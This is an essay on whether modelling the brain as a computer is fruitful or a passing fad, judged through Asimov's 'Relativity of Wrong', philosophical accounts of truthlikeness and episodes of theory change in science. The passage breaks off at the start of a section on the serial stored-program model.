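# Is modelling the brain as a computer fruitful or only the latest fad? A judgement by Asimov's "Relativity of Wrong"

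## The claim that the computer is only the latest metaphor, and Asimov's reply

The computer model of the brain explains what brains do, such as seeing, remembering or moving a hand, as computation. It took shape in the 1940s and 1950s, alongside the first electronic computers, and much of neuroscience and psychology still uses it. Long before that, people had compared the brain to other technologies, including fountains, clockwork, telegraph networks and telephone exchanges. Hardly anyone now believes those comparisons in their original form, and some critics expect the same to happen to the computer model. A possible reply is that a series of mistaken models can still get closer to the truth. The writer and biochemist Isaac Asimov defended that idea in an essay about the shape of the earth.

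### The argument from discarded machines

In his 1984 Reith Lectures on BBC radio, the American philosopher John Searle gave the critics' argument a form that people still repeat. *To Think or Not to Think* (Rapaport, 1988) reviews the book based on the lectures and describes one chapter as an attack on cognitivism, roughly the view that the mind works by processing information as a computer does. A web page of classic texts, *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (2013), reproduces the key passage. Searle said that because we understand the brain poorly, we are "constantly tempted to use the latest technology as a model". When he was a child, everyone assured him that the brain was a telephone switchboard ("What else could it be?"). The British neuroscientist Charles Sherrington thought it worked like a telegraph system, Freud compared it to hydraulic and electromagnetic systems, Leibniz compared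 it to a mill, and some ancient Greeks, or so Searle had heard, compared it to a catapult. Searle said the current metaphor was obviously the digital computer.

The Spectator (1984) retold most of the list that December. Even opponents of the claim that the computer is only the latest metaphor repeat versions of the list. The psychologist Gary Marcus (2015) opened *Face It, Your Brain Is a Computer* with a hydraulic pump for Descartes, a steam engine for Freud and a hologram for the neuroscientist Karl Pribram. The entries vary by author, and some are weaker examples than they seem. Leibniz, for one, brought up the mill to argue that machinery could not explain perception.

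Searle gave a history and a diagnosis, and the psychologist Robert Epstein later added a forecast in *The Empty Brain*, an essay published in the online magazine Aeon in 2016. Epstein took a longer history from a book by George Zarkadakis, an expert on artificial intelligence. It starts with the biblical story of a god who puts spirit into clay. Hydraulic engineering in the third century BCE then encouraged people to explain body and mind by the flow of fluids. The spring-driven automata of the 1500s eventually led Descartes to describe humans as complex machines. Electrical and chemical theories followed in the 1700s, and in the mid-1800s the German physicist Hermann von Helmholtz compared the brain to a telegraph. Epstein called the idea that brains process information "just another metaphor" and wrote that people will certainly replace it one day, either with a new metaphor or with actual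 knowledge.

Epstein argues that in half a century the metaphor has produced "few, if any, insights". He also says he challenged researchers at a prestigious institute to account for intelligent human behaviour without any reference to information processing, and that they still couldn't do so months later. He took this to show how hard it is to think without the metaphor. A defender of the computer model could take the same failure to mean that nobody has a better explanation.

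The fullest history behind the argument is *The Idea of the Brain* (2020), by the biologist Matthew Cobb of the University of Manchester, whose position is more guarded than Epstein's. According to *Making Sense of the Brain* (2020), a review in American Scientist, Cobb regards the link between brains and computers as merely a metaphor, which deserves no more belief than the hydraulic and electrical ones did, and suggests that it may have reached the end of its useful life. He also holds that there has been "no major conceptual innovation" in our overall understanding of how the brain works for more than half a century, which covers most of the time the computer model has been dominant. The reviewer agreed about the lack of innovation but rejected Cobb's verdict on the computer metaphor. *'The Idea of the Brain' explores the evolution of neuroscience*, in Science News, adds that Cobb treats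 the existence of objections to the metaphor as one sign that its end is near. But he does not think the comparison was a waste, because metaphors clarify thought.

Cobb also differs from Searle on why the older comparisons were abandoned. Searle makes it sound as if people simply moved on to the next gadget. In Cobb's account, quoted in Undark's *Book Review* (2020), the telephone exchange failed as a comparison because "biological discovery was outstripping the dominant technological metaphor": any switches in the brain did not behave like electrical ones. Cobb also doesn't think that new machines change theories by themselves. In *Peak Brain*, the historian Henry Cowles (2020) credits him with showing that machines and ideas about the brain have influenced each other. In *A Brief History of Wires in the Brain*, Cobb (2021) thinks the next metaphor is hard to predict, since experience suggests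 that future metaphors will draw on technology that nobody yet knows.

If we set aside these differences, the common core, which we can call the fad argument, goes like this:

1. In every period, people have explained the brain by comparing it with the most advanced machine they had.
2. Every such comparison before the computer turned out to be wrong, and researchers gave it up.
3. The computer is the most advanced machine people have now, and they compare the brain with it for the same reason as before.
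4. So the comparison with the computer is probably wrong too, and researchers will give it up.

People still make this argument. The neuroscientist Christof Koch told Quanta Magazine, in *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025), that people have always compared brains to the most advanced machinery, and the magazine's own list of machines that never measured up now includes the artificial neural network as well as the supercomputer. People disagree about whether past failures are good evidence about the present case. But even someone who accepts the whole argument still has to decide how much follows from the word "wrong". Epstein takes it to mean that the computer model has taught us almost nothing, but Cobb does not.

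### Neurons, computers, and what it means to compare them

A neuron is a nerve cell. According to American Scientist, a typical neuron receives signals from other cells through a bushy set of branches (the dendrites), processes them in the cell body, and passes the result along a single output fibre (the axon) to other neurons at junctions called synapses. The signal usually travels along the axon as a brief electrical pulse. A neuron's pulses are all much alike, so much depends on how often they come. In a passage that Rapaport quotes, Searle says that everything the senses deliver ends up in one common medium, "variable rates of neuron firing", which he thought the most remarkable fact about the brain. Learning strengthens or weakens synapses. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and, by Epstein's figure, 100 trillion connections between them.

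A stored-program computer is the ordinary kind, from a laptop to a supercomputer. Its memory holds both data and the instructions for handling the data as patterns of ones and zeros. Three short patterns side by side can stand for the letters of "dog", for example. Its processor fetches an instruction, carries it out (add these two numbers, copy this pattern there), and goes on to the next. The machine can be given a different job by changing the stored instructions, without changing the wiring. This makes it programmable. The Transmitter's *The Brain, in Theory, an excerpt* explains that a system is programmable if a user can give it instructions that make it behave in a certain way. Nobody programs a brain like that, and many people who say that the brain computes do not mean that it is a stored-program computer.

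It also matters whether the comparison is a metaphor, an analogy or a model. A metaphor is a loose likeness. If I call the heart an engine, I suggest power and steady motion but commit myself to very little. An analogy maps the parts and relations of one thing onto those of another closely enough to yield predictions. If the heart's valves correspond to a pump's, blood should go through them in only one direction, and a leaky valve should let some of it back. A model, in the scientific sense, is a description that stands in for the thing itself, often in equations or computer code. Researchers can work out how the model behaves and check the result against measurements, such as how much blood the heart moves with each beat.

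The reviewer in American Scientist answered Cobb by arguing that brains are computers just as literally as hearts are pumps, and few people would call it a fad to describe the heart as a pump.

Writers often use "metaphor", "analogy" and "model" interchangeably. Searle begins his short passage by saying that people use technology as a "model" and ends it by calling the computer "the metaphor". Matassi, Martinez and Mishra (2023) collected papers on the question in *Current thoughts on the brain-computer analogy*, with a subtitle to the effect that all metaphors are wrong but some are useful. One contributor, Romain Brette, asks in his title whether the idea of brains as computers is a metaphor, an analogy, a theory or a fact. The answer affects the fad argument, because researchers can test an analogy or a model and learn from how it fails, while a loose likeness is too vague to refute and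 can go out of fashion without being tested.

### Asimov and the student of English literature

Asimov's essay does not mention brains. The often-cited version, *The Relativity of Wrong* (1989), is a reprint in the magazine Skeptical Inquirer. The essay first appeared in Fantasy & Science Fiction, where Asimov wrote a regular science column. The magazine's index, *Stories (by author)*, dates it to October 1986. It became the title essay of a book in 1988.

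"The Relativity of Wrong" begins with a letter from a student of English literature. In an earlier column, Asimov had said he was glad to live in the century in which people finally understood the basis of the universe. He meant relativity, quantum theory and the discovery that galaxies and clusters of galaxies are the basic units of the universe, all achieved between 1900 and 1930. The student objected that people in every century have thought they understood the universe at last and have been wrong, so the one thing we can say about modern knowledge is that it is wrong. The student also quoted, with approval, Socrates' remark that he was the wisest man in Greece because he alone knew that he knew nothing.

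This is very nearly the fad argument, with the universe in place of the brain.

Asimov answered that people who thought the earth was flat were wrong, and so were people who thought it was a sphere. But if the student believed the two were equally wrong, he said, the student's view was "wronger than both of them put together". He thought the underlying mistake was to treat right and wrong as absolutes, so that everything short of perfectly right counts as totally and equally wrong.

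The 1989 reprint leaves out some of Asimov's everyday examples, which appear in a fuller text of *The Relativity of Wrong* republished in 2025. One child spells "sugar" as p-q-z-z-f and another as s-h-u-g-e-r. Both are wrong, but the first is obviously wronger. A child who writes "sucrose" also fails the spelling test but shows some knowledge of the subject. In arithmetic, someone who says 2 + 2 is 17 does better than someone who says it is purple, and 3.999 is nearly right. Saying that 2 + 2 is "an integer" is right, and saying that it is "an even integer" is righter.

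The last two examples pull apart in an interesting way. The answer 3.999 is false but close. "An integer" is true but tells us little. So there seem to be at least two things that make an answer better, closeness and informativeness, and Asimov doesn't say how to trade one against the other. (Philosophers have found it surprisingly hard to do so in general.)

His main example is the shape of the earth, where he can measure how wrong people were. Early civilisations had decent evidence for a flat earth, since plains and still water look flat. Around 350 BC Aristotle collected observations that fit a sphere but not a flat earth: some stars drop out of sight as a traveller goes north or south, the earth's shadow on the moon is always the arc of a circle, and ships disappear over the horizon hull first. About a century later Eratosthenes used the different lengths of shadows at different latitudes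 to calculate a circumference of 25,000 miles.

The theory that the earth is a sphere also turned out to be slightly wrong. Early telescopes showed that Jupiter and Saturn were visibly squashed. At the end of the seventeenth century, Newton explained that rotation lifts matter against gravity, most strongly at the equator, so a spinning planet should bulge there. Measurements in the eighteenth century confirmed that the earth does. Its diameter is 7,927 miles through the equator and 7,900 from pole to pole, a difference of about a third of 1 percent, which makes it an oblate spheroid. In 1958 the satellite Vanguard I showed that the bulge is a little larger south of the equator than north of it. Newspapers described the earth as "pear-shaped", though the deviation from an oblate spheroid was only a matter of yards.

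### Eight inches in the first mile

To compare these errors Asimov uses what he calls curvature, by which he means how far the surface falls away from perfect flatness over a mile. The figure for a sphere takes one line of geometry. Imagine standing on a ball of radius R and following a perfectly straight, level line for a distance d. The ground curves away underneath. At the far end of the line you are at a height h above the surface, so your distance from the centre of the ball is R + h. The line meets the radius under your starting point at a right angle, and Pythagoras gives

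(R + h)² = R² + d²,  and so  2Rh + h² = d².

Over short distances h is tiny compared with R. We can ignore h² and are left with

h ≈ d² / 2R.

Twice the radius is the diameter, 7,927 miles. For d = 1 mile, then, h is 1/7,927 of a mile, or 0.000126 of a mile, and a mile has 63,360 inches, so the drop is just under 8 inches. These are the two figures that Asimov gives. (In a geometry textbook "curvature" means 1/R, which is twice as large, but nothing in his argument depends on this.)

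| Shape | Drop in the first mile | Error, judged by the next shape |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0 | about 8 inches |
| Sphere | 8 inches everywhere | up to about 0.027 inch |
| Oblate spheroid | 7.973 to 8.027 inches | millionths of an inch |

The step from flat to spherical is thus about 300 times as large as the step from spherical to spheroidal, which is thousands of times as large as the step to the pear. Asimov seems to have used a shortcut for the spheroid's range, since 0.027 inch is a third of 1 percent of 8 inches. He gives a gap of 0.054 inch between the steepest and shallowest drop, but the proper formula for an ellipse, measured north to south, gives about 0.08 inch. With that correction, the errors still shrink at much the same rate.

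Asimov's unit needs more care, because "eight inches per mile" sounds like a slope, as though ten miles would give a drop of 80 inches. The drop grows with the square of the distance, so it is about 67 feet at ten miles and more than a mile and a quarter at a hundred. Asimov writes that the tiny difference "mounts up", and that nobody can map large areas or navigate long voyages without allowing for it. How wrong the flat-earth theory is therefore depends on what you use it for, since it works very well for laying out a field but very badly for crossing an ocean.

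He also notes that a flat earth either goes on forever or has an edge, whereas a spherical one is finite and has no edge. A theory can be off by only 8 inches in the first mile and still be badly mistaken about what kind of object it describes.

Asimov concludes that "theories are not so much wrong as incomplete". According to him, scientists get hold of a good concept and refine it as their instruments improve. The student, by contrast, seems to imagine that the earth might be spherical now, cubical next century and a doughnut the century after. Asimov argues that even apparent revolutions usually grow out of small refinements, because a theory that needed more than that would never have lasted. Later refinements also don't erase the achievements of earlier theories. The Greeks introduced latitude and longitude and drew reasonable maps of the Mediterranean without taking the roundness of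 the earth into account, and we still use latitude and longitude.

### Earth shapes or fashions

Asimov's reply is compatible with most of the fad argument. He agrees with the student that today's theories are, strictly speaking, wrong, and he could agree with Epstein that people will one day replace the computer model. But he denies that a theory is no better than the last one just because it is wrong and due for replacement. Eratosthenes still learned something about the earth when he treated it as a sphere, although that model was wrong and Newton's spheroid later replaced it.

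It is much less clear that the history of ideas about the brain looks like this. The flat earth, the sphere and the spheroid are all answers to one question, the shape of the earth, and a surveyor can measure how far off each is. The ideas about the brain address different questions. The nerve fluid is a claim about what travels through the body, the telephone exchange about how messages are routed, and the computer about what happens to them when they arrive. Nobody has a common measure for comparing their errors, as curvature in inches per mile allows for the shape of the earth.

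The hydraulic model also counts against Asimov's remark that a badly wrong theory would never have lasted. Epstein says the model survived for more than 1,600 years and handicapped medicine throughout. Cobb says there was no evidence for the early hydraulic and mechanical ideas, despite their power and longevity.

Neither argument alone can settle whether the history of brain models resembles that of models of the earth's shape or a series of fashions, in which the main change each time was the machine used for comparison. If it resembles the history of the earth's shape, each brain model should have contributed something that the next one kept, as latitude and longitude were kept, and people should have dropped each model because they had learned something about brains.

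## How to tell whether one wrong model is closer to the truth than another

It is easy to say which of two wrong answers about the shape of the earth is less wrong. Asimov compares one quantity, how far the surface drops in the first mile, and satellites have measured it accurately enough for his purposes. The older theories are also approximations of the newer ones. The drop over a distance d is h ≈ d²/2R, which approaches zero, the value for a flat earth, as the radius R grows without limit.

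Models of the brain have these advantages only in some cases. A model of a single neuron may predict that the cell will fire 20 times a second, and researchers can record the cell and compare. But "the brain works like a telephone exchange" doesn't predict any one number, so anyone who wants to compare it with the computer model first has to choose what to compare. Nobody has a finished theory of the brain against which to measure either model's error. Some findings from older brain models may survive as approximations, but the computer model has no obvious equivalent of R, a quantity that one could vary until the model reduced to the telephone exchange.

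Asimov didn't have the final truth, so he judged the flat earth by the sphere, and the sphere by the spheroid. This causes no problem when everyone agrees that the later theory is better, but critics of the computer model deny that it is better than earlier models of the brain. A more general account would have to explain what makes one false theory closer to the truth than another, regardless of which came later. Philosophers call this closeness truthlikeness, or verisimilitude.

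### Popper's definition and the proof against it

The philosopher Karl Popper held that scientists learn by refuting theories. If all they ever learn is that the latest theory is false too, it is hard to see how science progresses, so Popper especially needed an account of how one false theory can be closer to the truth than another. *In Defense of the Notion of Truthlikeness* (Johansson, 2016) quotes a passage in which he wanted to be able to say that Einstein's theory of gravity is probably not true but is "a better approximation to truth than Newton's". He wanted only to show that this statement makes sense, and did not expect to find a criterion for when scientists may make it.

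His definition uses the consequences of a theory, meaning every sentence that follows from it logically. Write A_T for the true consequences of a theory A, and A_F for the false ones. Then A is closer to the truth than B if

B_T ⊆ A_T and A_F ⊆ B_F,

and at least one of the two sets really differs. In words, A implies every truth that B implies and no falsehood that B doesn't, and it does better than B on at least one of the two counts.

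In 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved that, under this seemingly sensible definition, no false theory can be closer to the truth than another. *Why Popper's definition of truthlikeness fails* (Oddie and Cevolani, 2022) gives the proof in two short steps, which we can follow with Asimov's example.

The flat-earth theory and the sphere theory are both false. The sphere theory implies a truth that the flat-earth theory does not, that the earth's surface is finite and has no edge. It also implies a falsehood, that all the earth's diameters are equal. It therefore implies the combined sentence "the surface is finite and has no edge, and all the diameters are equal", which is false because its second half is false. The flat-earth theory doesn't imply this sentence, because it doesn't imply the first half. So the sphere theory has a false consequence that the flat-earth theory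 lacks, and it fails Popper's condition. The same argument applies to any false theory that implies a truth its rival does not.

The sphere theory can't win by getting rid of a falsehood either, because it loses a truth at the same time. The flat-earth theory implies that the ground does not curve. This is false, and the sphere theory does not imply it. But the flat-earth theory also implies the sentence "if all the earth's diameters are equal, then the ground does not curve", because it implies the second part. That sentence is true, since the earth's diameters are not all equal and logicians count an if-then sentence as true whenever its first part is false. The sphere theory can't imply the sentence, because the theory implies the first part and would then have to imply the second as well.

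The argument works for any two false theories, so Popper's definition can't support even Asimov's easiest judgement. The definition also makes every false theory worse than an empty truth such as "either it will rain or it won't", which has no false consequences. Popper was tempted to count only true consequences instead, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) points out that a false theory would then get better whenever someone added anything to it. For example, "there are nine planets, all made of green cheese" would be closer to the truth than "there are nine planets".

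Popper's account still has defenders. In *Some Remarks on Popper's Qualitative Criterion of Verisimilitude*, Fine (2019) treats it as a Pareto criterion, under which one theory beats another if it is at least as good in every respect and better in some. Such a rule can be reasonable and still leave most pairs of theories unranked, and to rank those one has to say which respects matter.

### Counting errors

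Tichý proposed counting mistakes instead of consequences. His example describes the weather as hot or cold, rainy or dry, and windy or still. If the weather is actually hot, rainy and windy, the forecast "cold, rainy, windy" has one error, "cold, dry, windy" has two, and "cold, dry, still" has three. All three forecasts are false, but counting their errors ranks them as most people would.

The method also works for forecasts that leave some conditions unspecified, by averaging the errors over every kind of weather the forecast allows. "Hot and rainy" allows for wind or no wind, so it has either no errors or one, an average of half an error. "It is either hot or it isn't" allows all eight kinds of weather and averages 1.5 errors. "Hot, rainy, still" is false but has only one error, so it is closer to the truth than that true but uninformative forecast. This is one possible answer to the puzzle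 in Asimov's arithmetic examples, where 3.999 is false but close and "an integer" is true but vague.

The philosopher Ilkka Niiniluoto proposed an alternative to averaging, a formula that gives extra credit for being specific. By that formula "cold, dry, still", which is wrong about everything, comes out closer to the truth than "cold and dry", which leaves open the possibility of wind. Averaging ranks them the other way round. The philosophers Gerhard Schurz and Paul Weingartner complain that there is no objective way to choose among such formulas.

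Miller raised a worse problem. Suppose people in another culture don't talk about rain or wind. They call the weather "Minnesotan" when it is either hot and rainy or cold and dry, and "Arizonan" when it is either hot and windy or cold and still. With "hot" and these two words, they can describe every kind of weather we can. In their language, the true weather is hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan.

| Forecast in our words | Errors | The same forecast in theirs | Errors |
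|---|---|---|---|
| Cold, rainy, windy | 1 | Cold, not Minnesotan, not Arizonan | 3 |
| Cold, dry, windy | 2 | Cold, Minnesotan, not Arizonan | 2 |
| Cold, dry, still | 3 | Cold, Minnesotan, Arizonan | 1 |

The ranking has reversed, although the weather and the forecasts are the same. We can't dismiss the new ranking on the grounds that "Minnesotan" is an artificial compound, because speakers of the other language can define "rainy" as "hot if and only if Minnesotan", and to them "rainy" will look like the compound.

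According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two replies are still viable. One is that only some words match real divisions in nature, and that we should count errors only in those words. Rain has causes and effects of its own, for instance, and it's not clear that Minnesotan weather does. We would then have to find out which divisions are real before we could count errors. The other reply, which Tichý gave himself, is that the two languages don't describe the same possibilities. In our language, "cold, rainy, windy" is one change away from the truth, while its supposed translation in theirs differs from the truth in every respect. If these relations are part of what makes a possibility the one it is, the translations are not translations, and the two rankings don't contradict each other. But then people with different concepts may be unable to compare their theories, which is a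 poor result for anyone who hoped to show that science progresses.

Odd predicates like Miller's can be respectable in neuroscience. Hot, rainy and windy can be replaced with three neurons, each of which either fires or stays silent in a given instant. Suppose that all three fire. One model predicts that only the first stays silent, and another predicts that all three do. Counted neuron by neuron, the first model makes one error and the second makes three. But researchers who study synchrony care about whether neurons do the same thing, and "neuron 2 does the same as neuron 1" is a predicate of Miller's kind. If we instead count errors about what neuron 1 does and whether each of the others matches it, the first model makes three errors and the second makes one. Both ways of counting are legitimate, and the choice depends on whether the model is supposed to explain the activity of single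 cells or their coordination. Modellers should say which before they look at the data.

### When nobody knows the truth

In the weather example we know the right answer. In science we usually don't, and some philosophers have concluded that truthlikeness is useless: anyone who knows the truth has no need of it, and anyone who doesn't know the truth can't measure it. The usual answer is that people estimate many things they can't observe. Let C₁, C₂ and so on be the possible complete truths, TL(A | Cᵢ) the truthlikeness of theory A if Cᵢ is the real one, and P(Cᵢ | e) the probability of Cᵢ on the evidence e. The expected truthlikeness of A is then

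Σ TL(A | Cᵢ) × P(Cᵢ | e).

If I know only that it's raining, I can expect the forecast "cold, rainy, windy" to have one fewer error than "cold, dry, windy", since they agree about everything else. But making this estimate requires a list of possible truths, and nobody could write one for the brain.

New facts don't always bring a theory closer to the truth, either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who believes that the solar system, which has 8 planets, has either 7 or 100. This person learns that there are more than 7, which is true, and logically concludes that there are 100. Similarly, a field with bad enough starting assumptions can collect sound observations for decades and end up further from the truth.

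### Phlogiston, caloric and epicycles

The history of chemistry includes some awkward cases for Asimov's claim that a theory which needed more than a small refinement would never have lasted. For most of the eighteenth century, chemists explained burning by phlogiston, a substance thought to escape from things as they burn. Others explained heat by caloric, a supposed weightless fluid that flows from hot bodies to cold ones. Both are on the philosopher Larry Laudan's well-known 1981 list of successful but false theories. When chemists replaced phlogiston with oxygen, they decided that burning takes something out of the air rather than adding something to it. They could not have made that change with a small correction to the amount of phlogiston.

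Even so, parts of the phlogiston and caloric theories survived. Phlogiston chemists had seen that burning, rusting and breathing are processes of one kind, and modern chemists agree. Pierre-Simon Laplace used the caloric theory to correct Newton's figure for the speed of sound, which was about 15 percent too low. A sound wave compresses air so quickly that the air heats up and pushes back harder. Laplace thought that the compression squeezed out a fluid, caloric. Textbooks still include his correction, but they no longer explain it with caloric.

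The philosophers Philip Kitcher and Stathis Psillos have built a general defence on cases like these. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* explains that they separate the parts of a discarded theory that produced its successes from the parts that contributed nothing, and argue that later theories kept the successful parts. Laplace's calculation depended on the heating but not on what heat was. This defence preserves much of Asimov's position but also changes it. Caloric was a false account of what heat is, attached to some calculations that worked, and not a rough version of the modern theory in the way that the sphere was a rough version of the spheroid.

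Earth-centred astronomy poses a different difficulty, because its fit to the data could always improve. In the models of Greek astronomers, a planet moves on a small circle, the epicycle, whose centre moves around a larger circle. If one epicycle doesn't match the planet's path, the astronomer can add another that rides on the first. A page from the University of Pennsylvania says the method "works too well": enough circles can approximate any path that repeats. Two are enough to draw an ellipse. If one circle has radius (a + b)/2 and turns one way, and a second has radius (a − b)/2 and turns the other way at the same rate, their sum is

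x = a cos t, y = b sin t,

which is an ellipse of half-width a and half-height b. (The planet would still speed up and slow down at the wrong places, and further circles could take care of that.)

So a close fit by epicycles is very weak evidence that planets ride on circles. Nor does it show that Greek astronomers understood the mathematics behind this result, Fourier analysis. Diagonal Argument's *From Kepler to Ptolemy 1* (2024) calls the claim that Ptolemy was doing an early form of it "Good math, bad history", and traces the claim to an oversimplified reading of a paper by the philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson. Adding epicycles can bring a planet's predicted direction in the sky closer to the observed one and still leave the planet in the wrong place. In Ptolemy's arrangement Venus always stays between the earth and the sun, so observers on earth should never see it nearly full, but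 Galileo did see it nearly full through his telescope.

Asimov himself says that Copernicus replaced something obvious with something apparently ridiculous. But he treats the change as a search for better ways to calculate planetary motion, and says the old theory lasted so long because its results were fairly good. He may be right about the calculations, but his account overlooks the fact that the earth and the sun changed places in the model.

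### Fresnel's equations without the ether

There is a neater example of survival in optics. When light strikes a window, most of it goes through and some bounces back. In the early nineteenth century the French physicist Augustin Fresnel worked out how much. For light that hits the surface head-on, the reflected share is

((n₁ − n₂)/(n₁ + n₂))²,

where n₁ and n₂ measure how strongly each material slows light down. For air (1.0) and ordinary glass (1.5) the result is 4 percent. Fresnel thought of light as a vibration in the ether, an elastic medium that fills all space. Physicists now think of it as a wave in the electromagnetic field and don't believe in the ether, but James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism yields the same equations.

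Around 1900, Henri Poincaré argued that people change their picture of the things a theory describes, but the relations between those things survive. The philosopher John Worrall revived the idea in 1989 as structural realism. On this view, the equations of successful theories describe the structure of the world, but we should be much less confident about what has that structure. Worrall called this "the best of both worlds" because it explains why theories succeed and also admits that scientists' ideas of what exists have changed drastically. It suggests checking the history of brain models to see whether a false comparison with a machine left behind equations that still describe nerves.

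Wright (2017), in *Fresnel's Laws, ceteris paribus*, argues that philosophers have badly distorted the history of Fresnel's equations. Maxwell believed in the ether, and so did his followers until at least 1905, so physicists did not drop the ether and keep the equations in a single step from Fresnel to Maxwell. Wright traces the equations past Einstein into modern optics and finds that they hold only in particular circumstances. This correction weakens the textbook story more than the idea that equations can survive a discarded theory, since physicists did eventually drop the ether and keep the equations. But the equations they kept have limits that Fresnel didn't know.

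Psillos's more basic objection, quoted by Stemeroff (2022), is that retained structure may be only "a pragmatic feature of scientific practice". Physicists may keep an equation because it is convenient and they know how to use it. There is also no good reason to admire only equations. The physicist Ludwig Boltzmann expected other achievements to last too. Many of his contemporaries regarded atoms as a dispensable picture, but atoms are still part of physics.

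### Kuhn's doubt about direction

Thomas Kuhn, the historian who wrote *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), agreed that science progresses but denied that this means getting closer to the truth. He thought scientists make progress by solving more puzzles. As *Kuhn, relativism and realism* explains, he compared scientific progress to biological evolution, which starts from primitive beginnings and isn't heading towards anything.

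Seven years later Kuhn went further in a postscript, reproduced on the website Brewminate. He had no doubt that Newton's mechanics solves puzzles better than Aristotle's, and Einstein's better than Newton's. But he saw "no coherent direction of ontological development" in the series, meaning no steady approach to a correct list of what exists. He thought Einstein's general relativity is in some important respects closer to Aristotle's physics than either is to Newton's. (He may have been thinking of Newton's gravity as a force that acts across empty space, which neither of the others accepts.) He also thought that nobody can say what is "really there" except in terms of some theory, so the idea of a match between theory and reality makes little sense.

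I think that last argument is the weaker of the two. We need some language to say that Venus goes around the sun, but its orbit doesn't depend on the language we use. The historical argument is better because it shows that calculations can improve steadily while the picture of the world swings back and forth.

Realists reply that the improvement needs explaining. William Newton-Smith argued that the growing predictive power of science "would be totally mystifying" if theories were not capturing more of the truth. Niiniluoto (2017), in *Optimistic realism about scientific progress*, defines progress as increasing truthlikeness and argues that the record of refuted theories is grounds for optimism. Laudan, in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, denies that approximate truth explains the success of science, because so many successful theories were badly wrong about what exists. The two sides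 disagree more about what explains success than about how to recognise it. Kuhn later named accuracy, consistency, breadth, simplicity and fruitfulness as standards that scientists share across revolutions. Someone who accepts all of Kuhn's doubts can still ask whether a new model of the brain does better than the old one, without claiming that the better model is closer to the truth.

### Four working tests

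No formula, then, will rank the telephone exchange and the computer by their distance from the truth. The cases above do suggest some signs of progress that researchers can check:

1. The claim keeps a fixed meaning while people test it.
2. Results of the older model survive in the newer one.
3. The model correctly predicts facts that nobody knew beforehand and nobody used in building it.
4. The model's errors shrink on data to which nobody has fitted it.

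All of them can mislead. Judging a theory by its retained results risks hindsight. The philosopher Kyle Stanford points out that we use today's theory to decide both what an old theory got right and which parts made it successful, so it is no surprise if the two lists agree. Psillos answers that historians can work out what produced a past success without looking at what came later, as one can with Laplace's calculation, but this takes discipline. It is also easy to credit a result to the wrong theory, as in Asimov's own example. Latitude and longitude are angles on a globe, and the Greek astronomers who introduced them knew that the earth was round, so these coordinates are hardly a legacy of the flat-earth theory.

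The emphasis on new predictions comes largely from the philosopher Imre Lakatos. He assessed research programmes rather than single theories. A research programme is a series of theories that share core assumptions, along with auxiliary assumptions that researchers adjust when something goes wrong. This approach suits the computer model, which is a practice containing many particular theories. A programme is progressive if the adjustments lead to new predictions and some of them come true, and degenerating if they only explain away what others have already found. Newton's programme was progressive when Edmond Halley used it to predict the return of a comet, which reappeared as predicted after Halley's death.

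But false ideas can also make successful predictions. In 1772 the astronomer Johann Bode publicised a simple number pattern in the planets' distances from the sun. Nine years later William Herschel discovered Uranus, whose distance was within about 2 percent of the next number in the pattern. Neptune, discovered later, was far from its predicted place, and most astronomers now regard the pattern as a coincidence or something close to it. A single success may therefore be luck, and a run of different ones is much better evidence. Lakatos also set no deadline for a degenerating programme to recover, so its defenders can always ask for more time.

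Epicycles can be adjusted to fit almost any path, and checking a model on new data guards against that kind of flexibility. A curve with ten adjustable numbers can pass exactly through ten points and be wildly wrong about the eleventh. Yet epicycles would do rather well on this test because planets repeat their paths, so circles that fit the last century of observations will also predict next year's positions. The phases of Venus, a different kind of observation, showed that Ptolemy's arrangement was wrong. New data are a serious test only if they differ from the old in some way that matters. A model can also improve by one measure while becoming less like the thing it models, as researchers have found with deep networks (many-layered artificial neural networks) used as models of the visual cortex.

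The demand for a fixed meaning comes first because the other tests depend on it. If defenders of a theory may redefine its terms after every failure, nothing can count against it. But applied too strictly, the demand would stop people from revising a term's meaning as they learn more. "Atom" once meant something indivisible, and physicists who split atoms did not conclude that atoms don't exist. Some philosophers explain such cases by saying that a scientific term refers to whatever causes the effects people introduced it to explain, so its users can change their minds about what that thing is like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this makes it too easy for a term to refer to something. By that rule, "phlogiston" would refer to whatever causes burning.

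For the brain, the greater danger is that people can broaden the meaning of "computer". Evidence that the brain is unlike a digital computer, the comparison Searle attacked, may not count against the claim that brains are computers in the way that hearts are pumps.

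## What people mean when they say the brain is a computer

"The brain is a computer" can mean at least five things. The most demanding claim is that the brain is a serial stored-program machine, which executes one instruction at a time. A weaker claim is that the brain runs algorithms, definite procedures that turn inputs into outputs, but has no software that anyone could load or replace. A third is that its computation is analog, or a mixture of analog and digital. Some people mean only that the brain processes information, and others only that a computer could simulate it.

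This order is rough, since analog computing counts as running an algorithm only on some definitions of "algorithm". But it matters which claim people are arguing about, because a successful simulation of a brain would not by itself establish any of the stronger ones.

We can test each claim on three objects: a laptop, a marble adding machine and a stomach. A simple marble adder has a row of toggles, each tipped to one side (0) or the other (1). A marble that lands on a toggle at 0 tips it to 1 and drops out. If the toggle is at 1, the marble tips it back to 0 and rolls on to the next toggle on the left. If the toggles read 011, which is 3 in binary, one more marble tips the two right-hand toggles to 0 and the third to 1, carrying the 1 as we do when adding on paper. The toggles then read 100, which is 4. "Stomach" here means only the bag that churns food in acid, not the nerves that control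 it.

| What the claim requires | Laptop | Marble adder | Stomach |
|---|---|---|---|
| It follows stored instructions one at a time | Yes, more or less | No | No |
| It runs an algorithm | Yes | Yes | No |
| It computes, by digital or analog means | Yes, digitally | Yes, digitally | No |
| It processes information | Yes | Yes | Only in a very weak sense |
| A computer can simulate it | Yes | Yes | Yes |

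### The serial machine

Marcus points out that scientists who resist the comparison usually have the serial stored-program machine in mind. The claim that the whole brain works like such a machine has already been refuted. If it were true, we would expect to find a store of instructions and some part that carries them out in turn, but researchers find that many regions are active at once during almost anything a person does.

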